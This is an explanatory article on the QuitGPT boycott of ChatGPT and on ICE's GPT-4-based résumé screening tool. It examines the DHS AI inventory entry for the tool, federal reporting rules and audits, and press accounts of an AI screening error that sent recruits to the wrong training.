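# ICE's reported use of OpenAI tools and the QuitGPT boycott

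## The QuitGPT boycott and its claim about ICE

QuitGPT is a campaign urging people to boycott ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. Activists in the United States started it in early 2026, after campaign finance records showed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, had given $25 million to a political committee backing President Donald Trump. The donation was the main complaint, but there were always others, including one about US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) agency that arrests, detains and deports people.

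QuitGPT had stated that complaint on its website by February 3, 2026: "ICE's resume screening tool is powered by OpenAI's GPT-4." GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, is a large language model, an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and can read, summarize, score and write text. QuitGPT's claim matches an entry in a list of AI uses that DHS published in January 2026. By July DHS had marked the tool as retired, so the claim is no longer current.

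### Organizers and demands

The organizers call themselves democracy activists who fear that AI companies are aiding authoritarianism in the United States. By February 17, QuitGPT had added that some of them had spoken publicly and others were anonymous. At a protest in March, the reporter for Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* met an organizer who wore a cardboard robot mask and gave his name as "The Last Friendly Robot."

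Psst.org, a nonprofit that helps tech workers disclose information safely, interviewed the organizers for *Raving Against the Machine*. They told it that the Brockman donation prompted the boycott. They had expected the donation to be a huge story, and when they complained about it to friends, the friends were willing to switch chatbots immediately. By their account, their first Instagram post drew 20 million views, and they then put much of their early effort into social media. Well-known supporters followed. Financial News' *ChatGPT boycott spreads in the U.S* (2026) lists the business professor Scott Galloway, the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman and the actor Mark Ruffalo, whose post about the boycott had more than 40 million views by February 18.

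According to Futurism (2026), people can join the QuitGPT boycott by quitting ChatGPT, canceling a paid subscription or spreading the word on social media. For those who still want a chatbot, the organizers recommend smaller services with stronger privacy, such as Confer and Lumo, and accept Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude as corporate alternatives. They advise against Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot.

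In February, the boycott's organizers promised to call it off once OpenAI's executives committed to ending all donations to Trump, Republicans and the technology industry's political committees. The text of that promise stayed the same between February 3 and February 17, although the heading above it changed from "Stop Buying Elections" to "Stop Funding ICE and Authoritarianism." In the later Psst.org interview, the organizers added a second demand, that OpenAI refuse to let its AI be used for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous weapons. Neither demand concerns résumés or includes cutting off ICE's access to OpenAI's models.

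### The donations and the other grievances

The Brockmans' $25 million went to MAGA Inc., a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with a candidate. Each gave $12.5 million, as TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* reported, and the gifts became public in January 2026. Townhall (2026), a conservative site, dates the donation to September 2025.

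QuitGPT's slogan that OpenAI's executives are "Trump's biggest donors" is true for one filing but not for all of 2025, and the campaign itself qualified the claim. The Brockmans were the largest donors in MAGA Inc.'s year-end report, by $5 million, but the cryptocurrency company Crypto.com gave more over the whole year, a total of $30 million. Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026), a public relations trade article from June, left out the qualification and called Brockman the committee's top donor of 2025.

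OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave $1 million to Trump's 2025 inaugural fund, a gift he had announced in December 2024. The campaign adds this to the Brockmans' money and concludes that "they" gave Trump 26 times more than any other major AI company. The arithmetic works if the next company gave $1 million. But the comparison sets personal gifts from three people against what the campaign describes as company giving, and it is fair to ask whether a boycott of OpenAI's product is aimed at OpenAI or at its president's bank account. (The organizers would presumably answer that the one fills the other.)

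The Brockmans also gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC that lobbies for looser regulation of AI. The campaign's own figure for spending against state AI laws is $50 million, and it puts the committee's total funds above $125 million. Its remaining grievances in February ranged widely:

- chatbot conversations that feed users' delusions, and emotional dependence on AI companions
- advertisements in ChatGPT
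- the electricity prices and environmental cost of data centers
- OpenAI's turn away from its origins as a nonprofit

At the end of February, OpenAI agreed to supply its models for the Pentagon's classified networks, hours after its competitor Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms. The agreement quickly became the campaign's most prominent complaint. By then, according to Farrant (2026) in *'Cancel ChatGPT'*, the boycott had largely become an argument about surveillance and weapons.

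### Why ICE was in the news

The résumé claim reached people who already had strong feelings about ICE and the people it was hiring. In January 2026 the agency announced that it had hired 12,000 new officers in less than a year. Foley (2026) reports in *ICE whistleblower warned of 'unprecedented lowering of standards' during hiring spree* that Congress had provided $75 billion to increase arrests and deportations, and that ICE was offering recruits a $50,000 signing bonus. Software that sorts applications would clearly be useful to an agency hiring that quickly.

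ICE also had trouble vetting the people it chose. Foley describes an August 2025 memo in which a supervisor of background checks warned that ICE was making final job offers before it had finished taking fingerprints, verifying identities and checking credit. The Associated Press separately found recruits with serious financial problems or accusations of misconduct in earlier jobs. Vetting is separate from reading résumés, so these failures don't show how well an AI screener worked. The memo became public only in September 2026, long after the boycott began.

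On January 7, 2026, an ICE officer shot and killed Renee Good in her car in Minneapolis. On January 24, Customs and Border Protection (CBP) officers shot and killed Alex Pretti, an intensive care nurse, in the same city. Both victims were American citizens. Some coverage mistakenly attributes both deaths to ICE. ICE and CBP are separate agencies, but they are easy to confuse because both are part of DHS and their officers were working in the same immigration crackdown in Minneapolis. The résumé screener in the DHS list belonged to ICE.

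Ten days after Pretti's death, the campaign's website included the line "ICE is killing Americans" directly after the paragraph with the résumé claim. The line names no victims. It is accurate about Good, but the organizers had the wrong agency if they also meant Pretti.

### GPT-4, ChatGPT and software built on a model

QuitGPT is boycotting ChatGPT, but its claim about ICE concerns GPT-4. Much of the confusion in later retellings comes from treating the two as the same thing.

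GPT-4 is a trained model that takes in text and returns text. ChatGPT is the app and website that OpenAI builds around its models, with a chat window, user accounts, saved conversations and subscriptions. OpenAI can change the model inside ChatGPT without most users noticing, and it has done so repeatedly. In April 2025, it removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT but continued to sell software developers access to it. A person who canceled ChatGPT in February 2026 was therefore giving up a product that no longer ran on GPT-4, the model in the complaint.

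Other organizations can build their own software on the same model. Suppose an employer wants help sorting job applications. A programmer, perhaps at a contractor, writes a program that takes the text of each résumé and adds instructions, such as the requirements of the post and a request to score the match. The program sends all this to the model through an API, a connection meant for other programs rather than for people. Back comes more text, say a score and some reasons, and the program displays it to someone in the personnel office. Nobody in this chain opens ChatGPT. (This is the general pattern, not a description of what ICE built.)

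An agency can use OpenAI's models without dealing with OpenAI. Microsoft sells access to them through its cloud service, Azure, which has a version for government customers, and the agency may buy that access through a contractor or reseller. In that case, the agency pays the intermediary, the intermediary pays Microsoft, and the amount OpenAI receives depends on its terms with Microsoft. A tool could therefore be "powered by OpenAI's GPT-4" even if the agency using it had no contract with OpenAI and no ChatGPT subscriptions. The tool would still depend on OpenAI's work, which is what the campaign cares about.

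ICE has since planned a broader arrangement. Wilkinson (2026), in *ICE plans AI assistant to have role in use case development*, reported in September that the agency intended to set up a platform it described as a secure access point to large language models, with no clear date for deployment. To tell whose AI ICE was using through such a platform, a reader would have to know which models the agency had connected to it.

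As early as February, Futurism confused the model with the product. It wrote in a summary of the campaign that ICE recruits with a tool "powered by ChatGPT," where the campaign itself had written GPT-4. Readers could easily picture ICE staff pasting résumés into ChatGPT. The distinction also affects what a boycott can do. Canceling a $20 subscription takes $20 a month from OpenAI but leaves the screening tool unchanged. The boycott could affect ICE only if OpenAI's management decided that the association was too damaging.

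### How many people took part

The campaign's published numbers grew from thousands to millions within weeks. All of them come from the organizers, including one of the March figures, reported in FOX 13 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026), and the June figure, reported in Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*.

| When | Figure | What the organizers counted | Reported by |
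|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | more than 17,000 | website pledges from people who had canceled or said they would | TechRadar |
| February 18 | more than 700,000 | people who joined on the website or through social media | Financial News |
| March 2 | more than 1.5 million | cancellations, website sign-ups and social media shares | Farrant |
| Early March | more than 2.5 million | cancellations, pledges and social media shares | FOX 13 News |
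| June 10 | 4 million | website signatures, social media share counts and "credible app usage data" | Tom's Guide |
| Undated, after the March protest | 4.5 million | people who joined through social media and the petition | Psst.org |

The count rose from 17,000 to 700,000 in a single month mostly because the organizers changed what they were counting, from people who pledged to cancel to anyone who had joined or shared a post. Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral* (2026) reported both kinds of number in February, with tens of thousands signed up and 700,000 claimed on the site. Someone who shares a post may never have had a ChatGPT account, and one person with several social media accounts could be counted more than once. The total will also miss people who saw a post and canceled without telling anybody.

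Nobody outside the campaign confirmed any of the totals. TechRadar called the numbers difficult to verify independently, and Psst.org noted that it had not verified what the organizers told it. The organizers estimate that they directly caused a little over 200,000 subscription cancellations, which is far below the headline figures. They put the resulting loss in OpenAI's market value at $1.5 billion. OpenAI was still a private company in June 2026, so this number seems to have been calculated rather than observed as a fall in share price. At $20 a month, 200,000 subscriptions bring in $48 million a year, and $1.5 billion is about 31 times that.

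Other people, and eventually the campaign itself, counted participants as people who had quit. The introduction to the Psst.org interview describes more than four million people canceling subscriptions, which the organizers' answer later in the interview contradicts. Everything-PR reported in June that 700,000 people had pledged to cancel, using a February total that had included social media shares. On *Bleeding the Future*, QuitGPT's website for a later campaign against Leading the Future, the organizers describe a boycott that "inspired millions of people to delete ChatGPT." This does not flatly contradict the 200,000 figure, because deleting a free app differs from canceling a subscription. But the published counts cannot support the claim, since they mix deletions with shares.

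Usage data does not settle the matter. The organizers told Psst.org that uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by almost 600% right after the Pentagon agreement, but without a baseline we can't tell how many people that was. The agreement was also front-page news, so some people may have uninstalled the app without knowing about the boycott. Financial News cites an estimate from the research firm Apptopia that ChatGPT's share of the US mobile market fell from 69.1% to 45.3% in the year to January 2026, all before the campaign got going. OpenAI counted more than 900 million weekly users in early March, so even 4.5 million people would be about half of one percent of its users.

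Platformer reported that about three dozen people gathered at OpenAI's headquarters on March 3. They talked about autonomous weapons, surveillance, data centers, billionaires and human extinction, but none of those quoted mentioned ICE. Several had not needed to quit ChatGPT because they already used Claude.

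## What the federal AI inventory recorded about ICE's résumé screener

QuitGPT's sentence about GPT-4 matches an entry in DHS's AI use case inventory, an annual public list of how its agencies use AI. The inventory, which DHS published on January 28, 2026, lists an ICE "AI-Assisted Resume Screening Tool" that used GPT-4 to review résumés and score candidates. ICE had started using it that month.

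The inventory entry for ICE's résumé screener is the best evidence for the QuitGPT campaign's claim because it is the government's description of its own software. But the description is short, and DHS has a history of leaving things out of its inventories and getting details wrong.

### How the inventory works

President Trump created the inventory by executive order in December 2020, and Congress made it a legal requirement two years later in the Advancing American AI Act. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) writes the instructions. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) applies the requirement to every federal agency except the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. An agency that uses no AI must post a notice saying so.

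Agencies had to send their lists to OMB by December 22, 2025, and publish them by January 28, 2026. The public deadline was originally December 2, but the government shut down for 43 days that autumn, according to *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, an article on the government technology news site FedScoop. The delay is how the 2025 inventory came to include a tool that started in 2026. ICE could have submitted the entry by the December 22 deadline, before the tool started, because agencies must also report AI they are only developing or buying.

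Each entry covers a use case, which OMB defines as a specific scenario in which an agency designs, buys or uses AI to carry out its work. An entry can therefore involve several products, and the same product can appear in more than one entry. Agencies must include AI that is built into other software, and AI that a contractor built or bought for them. OMB tells agencies to include a use if they are unsure whether it counts.

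The form has 23 general fields, though not every use needs all of them. The most informative ones ask:

- what problem the AI is meant to solve, and with what benefits
- what the system puts out
- when it went into operation
- whether the agency bought it, had it built under contract or made it in-house, and the name of any vendor
- what data went into training or testing the model
- whether it involves personal information, and whether it uses demographic variables such as race or age

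Nine more fields cover risk and apply only to deployed uses that the agency considers high-impact. The inventory has no field for the name of the underlying model, so ICE must have volunteered "GPT-4" in one of the free-text answers. Another office describing a similar tool could have left the name out and still followed the rules.

Every entry also has one of four statuses:

- **Pre-deployment:** the agency is still developing or acquiring the tool.
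- **Pilot:** the agency is using it in a limited test.
- **Deployed:** the agency is actively authorizing or using it.
- **Retired:** the agency listed it in the previous year's inventory and has since stopped developing or using it.

Under these definitions, an agency can classify a tool as deployed if staff have permission to use it, even if nobody does. It can also classify a tool that never got beyond development as retired.

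### What agencies can leave out

The inventory excludes AI that is part of a national security system. It also excludes most basic and applied research, but agencies must report research that aims to produce a tool for their own use or that already influences decisions about individuals.

Agencies report other uses to OMB but withhold them from the public when disclosure would conflict with the law or government-wide policy. The main example is the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act. If only some details are sensitive, OMB requires the agency to publish the rest, and it bars agencies from withholding a use to hide inefficiency or lawbreaking, or to avoid embarrassment. The *Glossary* of an unofficial website about the inventory quotes DHS's description of its own list as covering "unclassified and non-sensitive" uses, and "non-sensitive" is vaguer than any term in OMB's test.

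OMB lists 20 common office uses of AI that an agency may report once for the whole agency, without a separate entry for each tool or office. They include writing first drafts, summarizing long reports, sorting email, generating code and searching an agency's own documents. If hundreds of ICE employees used a chatbot to draft memos, the public inventory might show a single line for all of them, with no mention of ICE or the company behind the chatbot.

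This category is large. According to FedScoop, Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said that in 2025 more than three-quarters of the large agencies reported giving at least 10,000 employees a major chatbot such as ChatGPT, Copilot or Gemini. Scoring job applicants isn't among the 20 common uses. Even a listed use needs its own entry if the agency decides it is high-impact.

### The high-impact label

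OMB calls a use of AI high-impact when its output is a principal basis for agency decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. It also presumes that certain uses are high-impact, including many that involve law enforcement or biometrics. An agency can review one of these uses and decide that it doesn't meet the definition, in which case the extra safeguards don't apply.

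DHS often presumed that an AI use was high-impact and then decided it was not. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) counted 46 such cases among the department's active uses in the January inventory, alongside 51 high-impact uses and 108 that were not high-impact. When OMB combined every agency's list in April, it had only 110 such cases across the whole government. For most of its 46, DHS's reason was that the AI supported a decision but was not the principal basis for it.

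Critics think the test makes this too easy. Valerie Wirtschafter, who studies AI policy at the Brookings Institution, called the definition "extremely narrow." Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to tell whether a system is the principal basis for a decision, because most such systems exist to inform a person. She would rather ask whether the AI is part of the decision at all. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, argues that DHS avoids the riskier label by pointing to a human who reviews the output, and that this defense rests on a fallacy.

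DHS did not use this defense for the résumé screener, though it might have been able to. ICE's technology chief, Dustin Goetz, has described a human in the loop who validates the AI's résumé work, according to MeriTalk, another site on government technology. If he was talking about the same tool, DHS could have argued that a person made the decision and the score only helped. Instead, it labeled the tool high-impact, which under OMB's definition means DHS considered the scores a principal basis for decisions that mattered to applicants. The label reflects the department's judgment of the tool and doesn't show how much attention recruiters gave the scores.

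### The résumé screener's entry

Most of what is publicly known about the entry comes from FedScoop, which described it in the article on the January inventory.

| Field | What the January entry contained |
|---|---|
| Name | AI-Assisted Resume Screening Tool |
| Agency | ICE |
| Start | January 2026 |
| Function | uses OpenAI's GPT-4 to review résumés and score candidates |
| Vendor | not reported by FedScoop |
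| High-impact | yes |
| Pre-deployment testing | in progress |
| Impact assessment | in progress |
| Independent review | in progress |
| Monitoring for harmful effects | in progress |

The vendor is the most important missing detail for understanding ICE's relationship with OpenAI. The vendor field is for whoever supplied the tool, which could be OpenAI, a contractor or a cloud company. If ICE's own staff built it, there might be no vendor to name. The field can be informative, as in the entry for ICE's translation tool, where the agency disclosed that it had worked with Microsoft Azure. FedScoop's account of the résumé screener identifies OpenAI only as the maker of GPT-4, so it doesn't show that ICE had a contract with OpenAI or paid it directly.

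The reference to "GPT-4" is a little odd, because the model was almost three years old in January 2026. ICE may have launched a new tool on an old model. Ueland has said that slow purchasing and security checks often leave agencies with outdated technology. Or someone may have used "GPT-4" loosely to mean a later OpenAI model with GPT-4 in its name. The campaign's claim holds in either case, since all of these models are OpenAI's.

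FedScoop does not report which jobs ICE used the tool for, how many applicants it scored, what a low score led to or whether rejected applicants were told about it. It also doesn't give ICE's answers on staff training, a fail-safe or an appeal process, which the risk fields also cover. NBC News had already reported that an error in an ICE résumé tool sent recruits to offices without training, but FedScoop could not confirm whether it was the same tool.

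ICE was using the tool with four steps unfinished, and was still carrying out the testing that is supposed to come before use. It had not missed OMB's deadline, because agencies had until April 3 to complete the safeguards for high-impact AI. ICE's face recognition app, Mobile Fortify, in use since May 2025, also had several unfinished safeguards in January.

As of January 2026, ICE had reported that it had begun using an OpenAI model to score people who applied to work there, and DHS considered the use significant enough for the strictest category. ICE had no apparent reason to invent this, since a false entry would have brought it extra obligations and no benefit. QuitGPT was making its claim by February 3, six days after DHS published the list, and nothing in the public record then contradicted it.

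### The April deadline and the retirement

OMB required agencies to have its minimum safeguards in place for high-impact AI uses by April 3, 2026, or to "safely discontinue" those uses. OMB allowed two exceptions. An agency's chief AI officer could waive a safeguard after finding in writing that it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency then had to publish a summary of the waiver. Pilots limited in scale and length were also exempt, although agencies were still supposed to apply the safeguards where practicable.

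Several agencies revised their inventories around the deadline. DHS took until July. Its update listed four uses that it had retired since January, as FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reported. Two were ICE's, and both were high-impact:

- the résumé screener, first deployed in January 2026
- the "Hurricane Score," which ICE had used since February 2019 to rate, from one to five, how likely a person was to disappear while their immigration case was pending

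The others were a Coast Guard system for spotting people in distress in the water and a coding tool at CBP.

FedScoop reported no reason for retiring the résumé screener, and DHS did not answer its request for comment. Wilkinson wrote in September that ICE had retired the screener, but also gave no reason. Wade Billings, co-founder of a think tank on emerging technology and one of the outside experts FedScoop quoted, said that AI systems are biased and that résumé screeners favor applicants who know how to write for them. These are reasonable objections to this kind of software, but Billings was not describing anything ICE had found. FedScoop also noted that ICE's rapid hiring and vetting were under scrutiny at the time, but did not give this as the reason for the retirement.

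ICE may well have retired the tool because of the April deadline. The tool had four unfinished safeguards in January, unfinished safeguards became grounds for stopping in April, and ICE had stopped using it by July. But ICE could also have retired it because the scores weren't useful, a contract ended, it had found a replacement or it had less hiring to do. The boycott is another conceivable cause, but the only evidence for it is the order of events. Unfinished safeguards in January did not always lead to retirement, since Mobile Fortify had them too, and DHS kept it in use and filled in the missing answers.

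The inventory doesn't show whether ICE met the deadline, because the form has a field for when a use began but none for when it ended. ICE did what OMB required if it switched the screener off by April 3, but not if it kept the tool running into May or June with the safeguards unfinished and no waiver. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a technology policy nonprofit, raised the same issue about all the high-impact uses that had lacked safeguards in January. He told FedScoop that people should have "pretty big questions" about what happened between April and July.

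The date of the update is slightly uncertain. FedScoop reported that DHS posted it in July, while EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) refers to a June 12 update. Both could be right, since DHS may have finished the file on June 12 and posted it a month later. That would fit the listing of an airport screening tool that went live on June 11. In that case, ICE had retired the résumé screener by June 12. If ICE retired it as late as July, the tool lasted about six months at most, and it could have lasted only a few weeks.

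### Audits of the DHS inventory

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has been finding fault with these inventories for years. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reviewed the first round, in which twenty agencies reported about 1,200 current and planned uses. Only five agencies gave complete information for every use. GAO told DHS to add the missing information and make its data follow the instructions. DHS agreed, and in March 2024 it offered its 2023 inventory as proof that it had done so, but GAO found that gaps remained.

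In a separate review in February 2024, GAO found that DHS did not verify whether the uses on its list were AI. One of the two cybersecurity uses listed was not. A similar mistake is unlikely for the résumé screener, because a tool that runs on GPT-4 is clearly AI.

Omissions are a bigger problem. In February 2025, DHS's inspector general reported that the department had initially left 66 AI uses out of its mandatory reporting, including ICE's facial recognition system, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). EconoTimes adds that all 66 were on the department's internal list, and that DHS had excluded them from the public one without a formal justification. So DHS knew about these tools, and either chose not to publish them or didn't make sure that the two lists agreed.

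Sixty-six was a lot at the time. DHS's whole public inventory listed 67 uses for 2023 and 158 active ones for 2024, according to Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow*. The inspector general made 20 recommendations, including that the department's agencies start following its process for identifying and tracking their AI. DHS accepted all 20, according to Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025).

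DHS's January 2026 inventory was an improvement. It had 238 entries, 51 of them from ICE, nearly double ICE's number a year earlier. In February, GAO found that the inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes. GAO was checking whether DHS had supplied the information, so its finding did not establish that any system worked accurately or show how the systems affected people. Such a check also can't be expected to catch a tool that DHS never listed.

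The July update exposed some mistakes in the January list. ICE had listed the translation tool it uses in immigration interviews as pre-deployment, but the update gave a start date of June 2025, so the tool had already been running for about seven months when the January list came out. DHS had also listed the Coast Guard's rescue system as a pilot in January, but the update indicated that it had been in operation since September 2024.

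In at least two cases, DHS got a tool's status wrong, each time listing a working tool as less far along than it was. The résumé screener's January start date depends on ICE's records being accurate, and the tool may have been in use earlier. It is much more certain that the screener existed and used GPT-4, since picking the wrong status from a menu is a different kind of mistake from naming a model the tool doesn't use.

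DHS also removed information in July. CBP decided that an identity app for travelers was no longer high-impact, gave no justification, and erased its earlier answers about risk. ICE moved its license plate tool from deployed back to pilot and deleted its risk answers, though these had all read "in-progress." DHS also dropped from the list, without explanation, an assistant that helped Transportation Security Administration staff answer the public's questions. Tom Bowman, a lawyer at the Center for Democracy and Technology, complained to FedScoop that DHS discloses less about a system as soon as it lowers the risk rating.

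Completed answers can also lack detail. The updated entry for Mobile Fortify includes a question about whether anyone monitors the tool for harm to privacy and civil rights. The answer is "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established," with no results or error rate. If ICE had kept the résumé screener and finished its safeguards, the public would probably have got four similar sentences, which would not have shown whether the scores were accurate or whether the tool treated older applicants or women fairly.

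In *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (October 2026), Levinson-Waldman and Stafford argued that DHS and ICE had failed to meet even the Trump administration's own minimal transparency standards. Their conclusion differs from GAO's because GAO asked whether the required information was in the inventory in January, while Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, writing after the July changes, asked whether the public could use the inventory to judge the risks of a particular system. For the résumé screener, the public clearly could not. Someone who applied to ICE in February 2026 could learn from the inventory that software might score them, but almost nothing about how.

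The same month, DHS issued a new AI directive. Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, reported that it lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including the bans on certain uses. The directive came too late to have contributed to the résumé screener's retirement, but it could affect the next tool of this kind.

### What a missing entry leaves open

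The résumé screener is the only reported entry in which ICE named an OpenAI model, but ICE may have used others. A second tool could be missing from the inventory because it belongs to a national security system, because DHS withheld it, or because it counts as ordinary office work. It could also have been left out by mistake, like the 66, or listed under a contractor's name with no model specified. Palantir's tool for sorting tips to ICE, for instance, runs on what the inventory calls commercially available large language models.

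Other agencies' public inventories have also left out many AI uses. In 2026, the FBI's top AI official said the bureau had 139 approved uses, more than double the number in its public inventory, FedScoop reported. Some of the omissions may be legal, because much of the FBI's work concerns national security. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425 in one year. A spokeswoman said the agency had made no major changes to its strategy or its use of AI, but had started reporting research projects that it used to leave out.

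FedScoop filed a public records request about ICE's planned platform for large language models, which the agency calls STELLA and the inventory lists as the ICE Enterprise AI Assistant. In September, ICE replied that it was still deciding which models to use, Wilkinson reported, and it did not name the AI companies involved. The inventory entry still listed the tool as in pre-deployment.

The "retired" label applies only to the résumé screener, so it doesn't rule out that ICE now reads résumés with different software or uses GPT-4 for something else. Under OMB's rules, ICE must list the screener as retired in one more annual inventory, after which it can delete the entry.

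## Press reports and official remarks on AI in ICE hiring

Public signs that ICE was reading résumés with AI appeared before DHS published its inventory. Dustin Goetz, the agency's technology chief, talked about it at a conference in November 2025. In January 2026, NBC News reported that an AI tool had sent new ICE recruits to the wrong training. Goetz did not name the model his staff had used, and neither did any of the outlets that retold NBC's story.

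### The training error

Two officials told NBC about a mistake ICE made during its 2025 hiring surge, according to Police1's *AI screening error led to ICE hires being deployed while undertrained*. They spoke anonymously because they did not have permission to discuss the matter. At the time, recruits who were already law enforcement officers took four weeks of online courses. Everyone else had to attend an eight-week course in person at the Federal Law Enforcement Training Center in Georgia, which covered immigration law and firearms and included fitness tests.

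ICE used the AI tool to find applicants with police experience. The Independent's *AI error pushed new ICE agents into the field without proper training* explains that the tool put people on the online track if the word "officer" appeared anywhere in their résumés. This included compliance officers and people who had only written that they hoped to become ICE officers. Futurism also mentions mall security officers. The tool classified most new applicants as experienced, including many who had never worked for a police force.

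ICE discovered the problem in mid-fall, more than a month into the surge. It began checking new hires' résumés by hand and calling the misplaced recruits back to Georgia. By then, some had already reported to field offices. The officials did not know how many recruits had missed the academy, or how many of those had gone out to make arrests. They said field offices give new officers more training before sending them onto the street, and the misplaced recruits had probably received it.

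DHS later confirmed the error but disputed its seriousness. A spokesperson told The Daily Beast (*ICE Barbie's Recruitment Blitz Hit by Embarrassing Tech Error*) that a technological "snag" had affected only 200 of 12,000 hires, that all 200 had reported to Georgia for the full course, and that ICE had put nobody on enforcement duty without appropriate training. The spokesperson also said that "two-thirds of the applicants were not hired." If this refers to the applicants whom the tool misplaced, there were about 600 of them, including the 200 ICE hired.

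DHS's figure of 200 hires and the other account's "most new applicants" can both be true. DHS expected more than 85% of the new hires to be experienced officers. If the applicants were similar, most of them belonged on the online track, and the tool correctly placed most of the people it sent there. By the same estimate, fewer than 1,800 of the 12,000 hires lacked police experience. These were the people the error could have harmed, and it would have affected at least one in nine of them. The figure of 200 is the only count anyone has given, and DHS published no evidence for it.

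The error also made ICE's hiring totals look better than they were. One of the officials told NBC that ICE had, on paper, met its target of 10,000 new officers by the end of 2025, but had not put that many on the street because it had to retrain people.

In July 2026, ICE lengthened its academy course and told past graduates to attend additional training, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *ICE skipped basic checks in rush for recruits, whistleblower says* (2026). The article says the surge had cut the course from about ten weeks to six, though NBC's sources said eight. DHS's inspector general is also looking into the surge, having announced a review of ICE's hiring and training on February 5 (Immigration Policy Tracking Project, 2026). His auditors could presumably find out which software made the mistake.

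### Goetz's account of the hiring sprint

Goetz, then ICE's acting chief information officer, spoke at a cybersecurity summit in Reston, Virginia. ACT-IAC, an association of government technology officials and contractors, organized the summit and published the talk as a podcast episode, *ICYMI*, with a transcript.

Goetz said that ICE's "major hiring sprint" had drawn about 35,000 applicants at first and later about 60,000, and that reading their résumés in the traditional way would have taken years. He put together a "strike team" that gathered applications from the federal jobs site USAJOBS and other sources, converted them to a standard format and "put AI into the mix." The team got through "a huge amount of resumes" in three or four days and saved about two years of labor. He called the project a proof of concept.

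MeriTalk reported that the 60,000 applications were to Goetz's own office, which hires technology staff, and Nextgov/FCW's *ICE — overwhelmed with applicants — leans on cyber talent program* (2025) also described them that way. The transcript doesn't support this. Goetz gave the number while talking about ICE's hiring in general, and he said the administration wanted "as many boots on the ground as possible," which suggests officers rather than technology staff. Later in the talk he complained that 12,000 to 13,000 law enforcement officers were ahead of "the IT guys" in the hiring queue. Most likely, his staff sorted applications for the whole agency, and most of the applicants wanted to be officers.

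His claim about the labor saved is plausible. Two years of full-time work is 4,160 hours, which allows a little over four minutes for each of 60,000 résumés, or about seven minutes each if the AI had read only the first 35,000. Either is a reasonable time for a first check of whether someone meets the basic requirements, though not for a careful assessment. But the two years are one person's working time. A team of 24 temporary readers could have done the same work in a month, so ICE didn't need AI to avoid a delay of years.

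Goetz also said that "we have human intervention at all checkpoints" and that people were validating the AI's work. He did not say how many résumés they read. Spending one minute on each of 60,000 would take 1,000 hours, or about 31 people working full-time for the four days. They more likely checked a sample, looked only at the applicants the AI had approved, or did the checking later. In the first two cases, no person would have read the résumés of many applicants the AI turned down. Goetz's account shows that the AI was fast, but he gave no error rate by which to judge its accuracy.

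After the résumé trial, ICE took the same approach to background checks, working with its Office of Professional Responsibility, which vets recruits. The supervisor who warned about skipped checks in an August 2025 memo was a unit chief in that office. Before the surge, his staff took seven to ten days to run a preliminary check on each recruit, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. In summer 2025, ICE also told them to do without polygraph tests and the full security form. The supervisor blamed these shortcuts, not AI. His complaint came about three months before Goetz's remarks.

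### Whether the accounts describe one tool

NBC's sources, Goetz and the inventory all describe AI that read résumés for ICE within a few months of each other. But the details don't justify combining these accounts into one story in which GPT-4 sorted 60,000 applicants and untrained officers went into the field as a result.

| | NBC's sources | Goetz | Inventory entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | in use by mid-fall 2025 | "recently," as of November 2025 | began in January 2026 |
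| Purpose | find applicants with police experience | speed up the review of applications | review résumés and score candidates |
| Jobs | law enforcement officers | probably mostly law enforcement officers | not reported |
| Model | not reported | not named | GPT-4 |
| Human checks | manual review after the error | people validated the AI's work | not reported |

The dates are the best evidence against a link between GPT-4 and the training error. ICE found the error in the fall of 2025, and a tool first used in January 2026 could not have caused it. But the inventory's start date may be wrong, since the same inventory gave the wrong status for ICE's translation tool. ICE may also have tested the résumé screener in the fall and recorded only its official launch date.

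The purposes also differ slightly. NBC's sources described a tool that checked whether each applicant had police experience, while the inventory describes one that gave a score. A single program could do both. Goetz said only that ICE was using AI to "facilitate qualification," which could mean either.

The mistake looks more like the result of a simple keyword search than of a large language model. GPT-4 can normally tell a compliance officer from a police officer when asked, but it could have made the same mistake if ICE had given it bad instructions, such as to select everyone who mentioned being an officer. People also use "AI" so loosely that NBC's sources could have meant almost any automated filter.

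The tool in NBC's story and the one in Goetz's talk may well be the same. Both were in use in the fall of 2025 and read résumés for the hiring surge, and it would be odd for ICE to run two separate AI systems on the same applications. But Goetz presented his project as a success in November, after ICE had discovered the training error, and he did not mention any mistake. He may have been talking about different software, or he may not have wanted to bring up the error at a conference where the host had just told the audience that the press was present.

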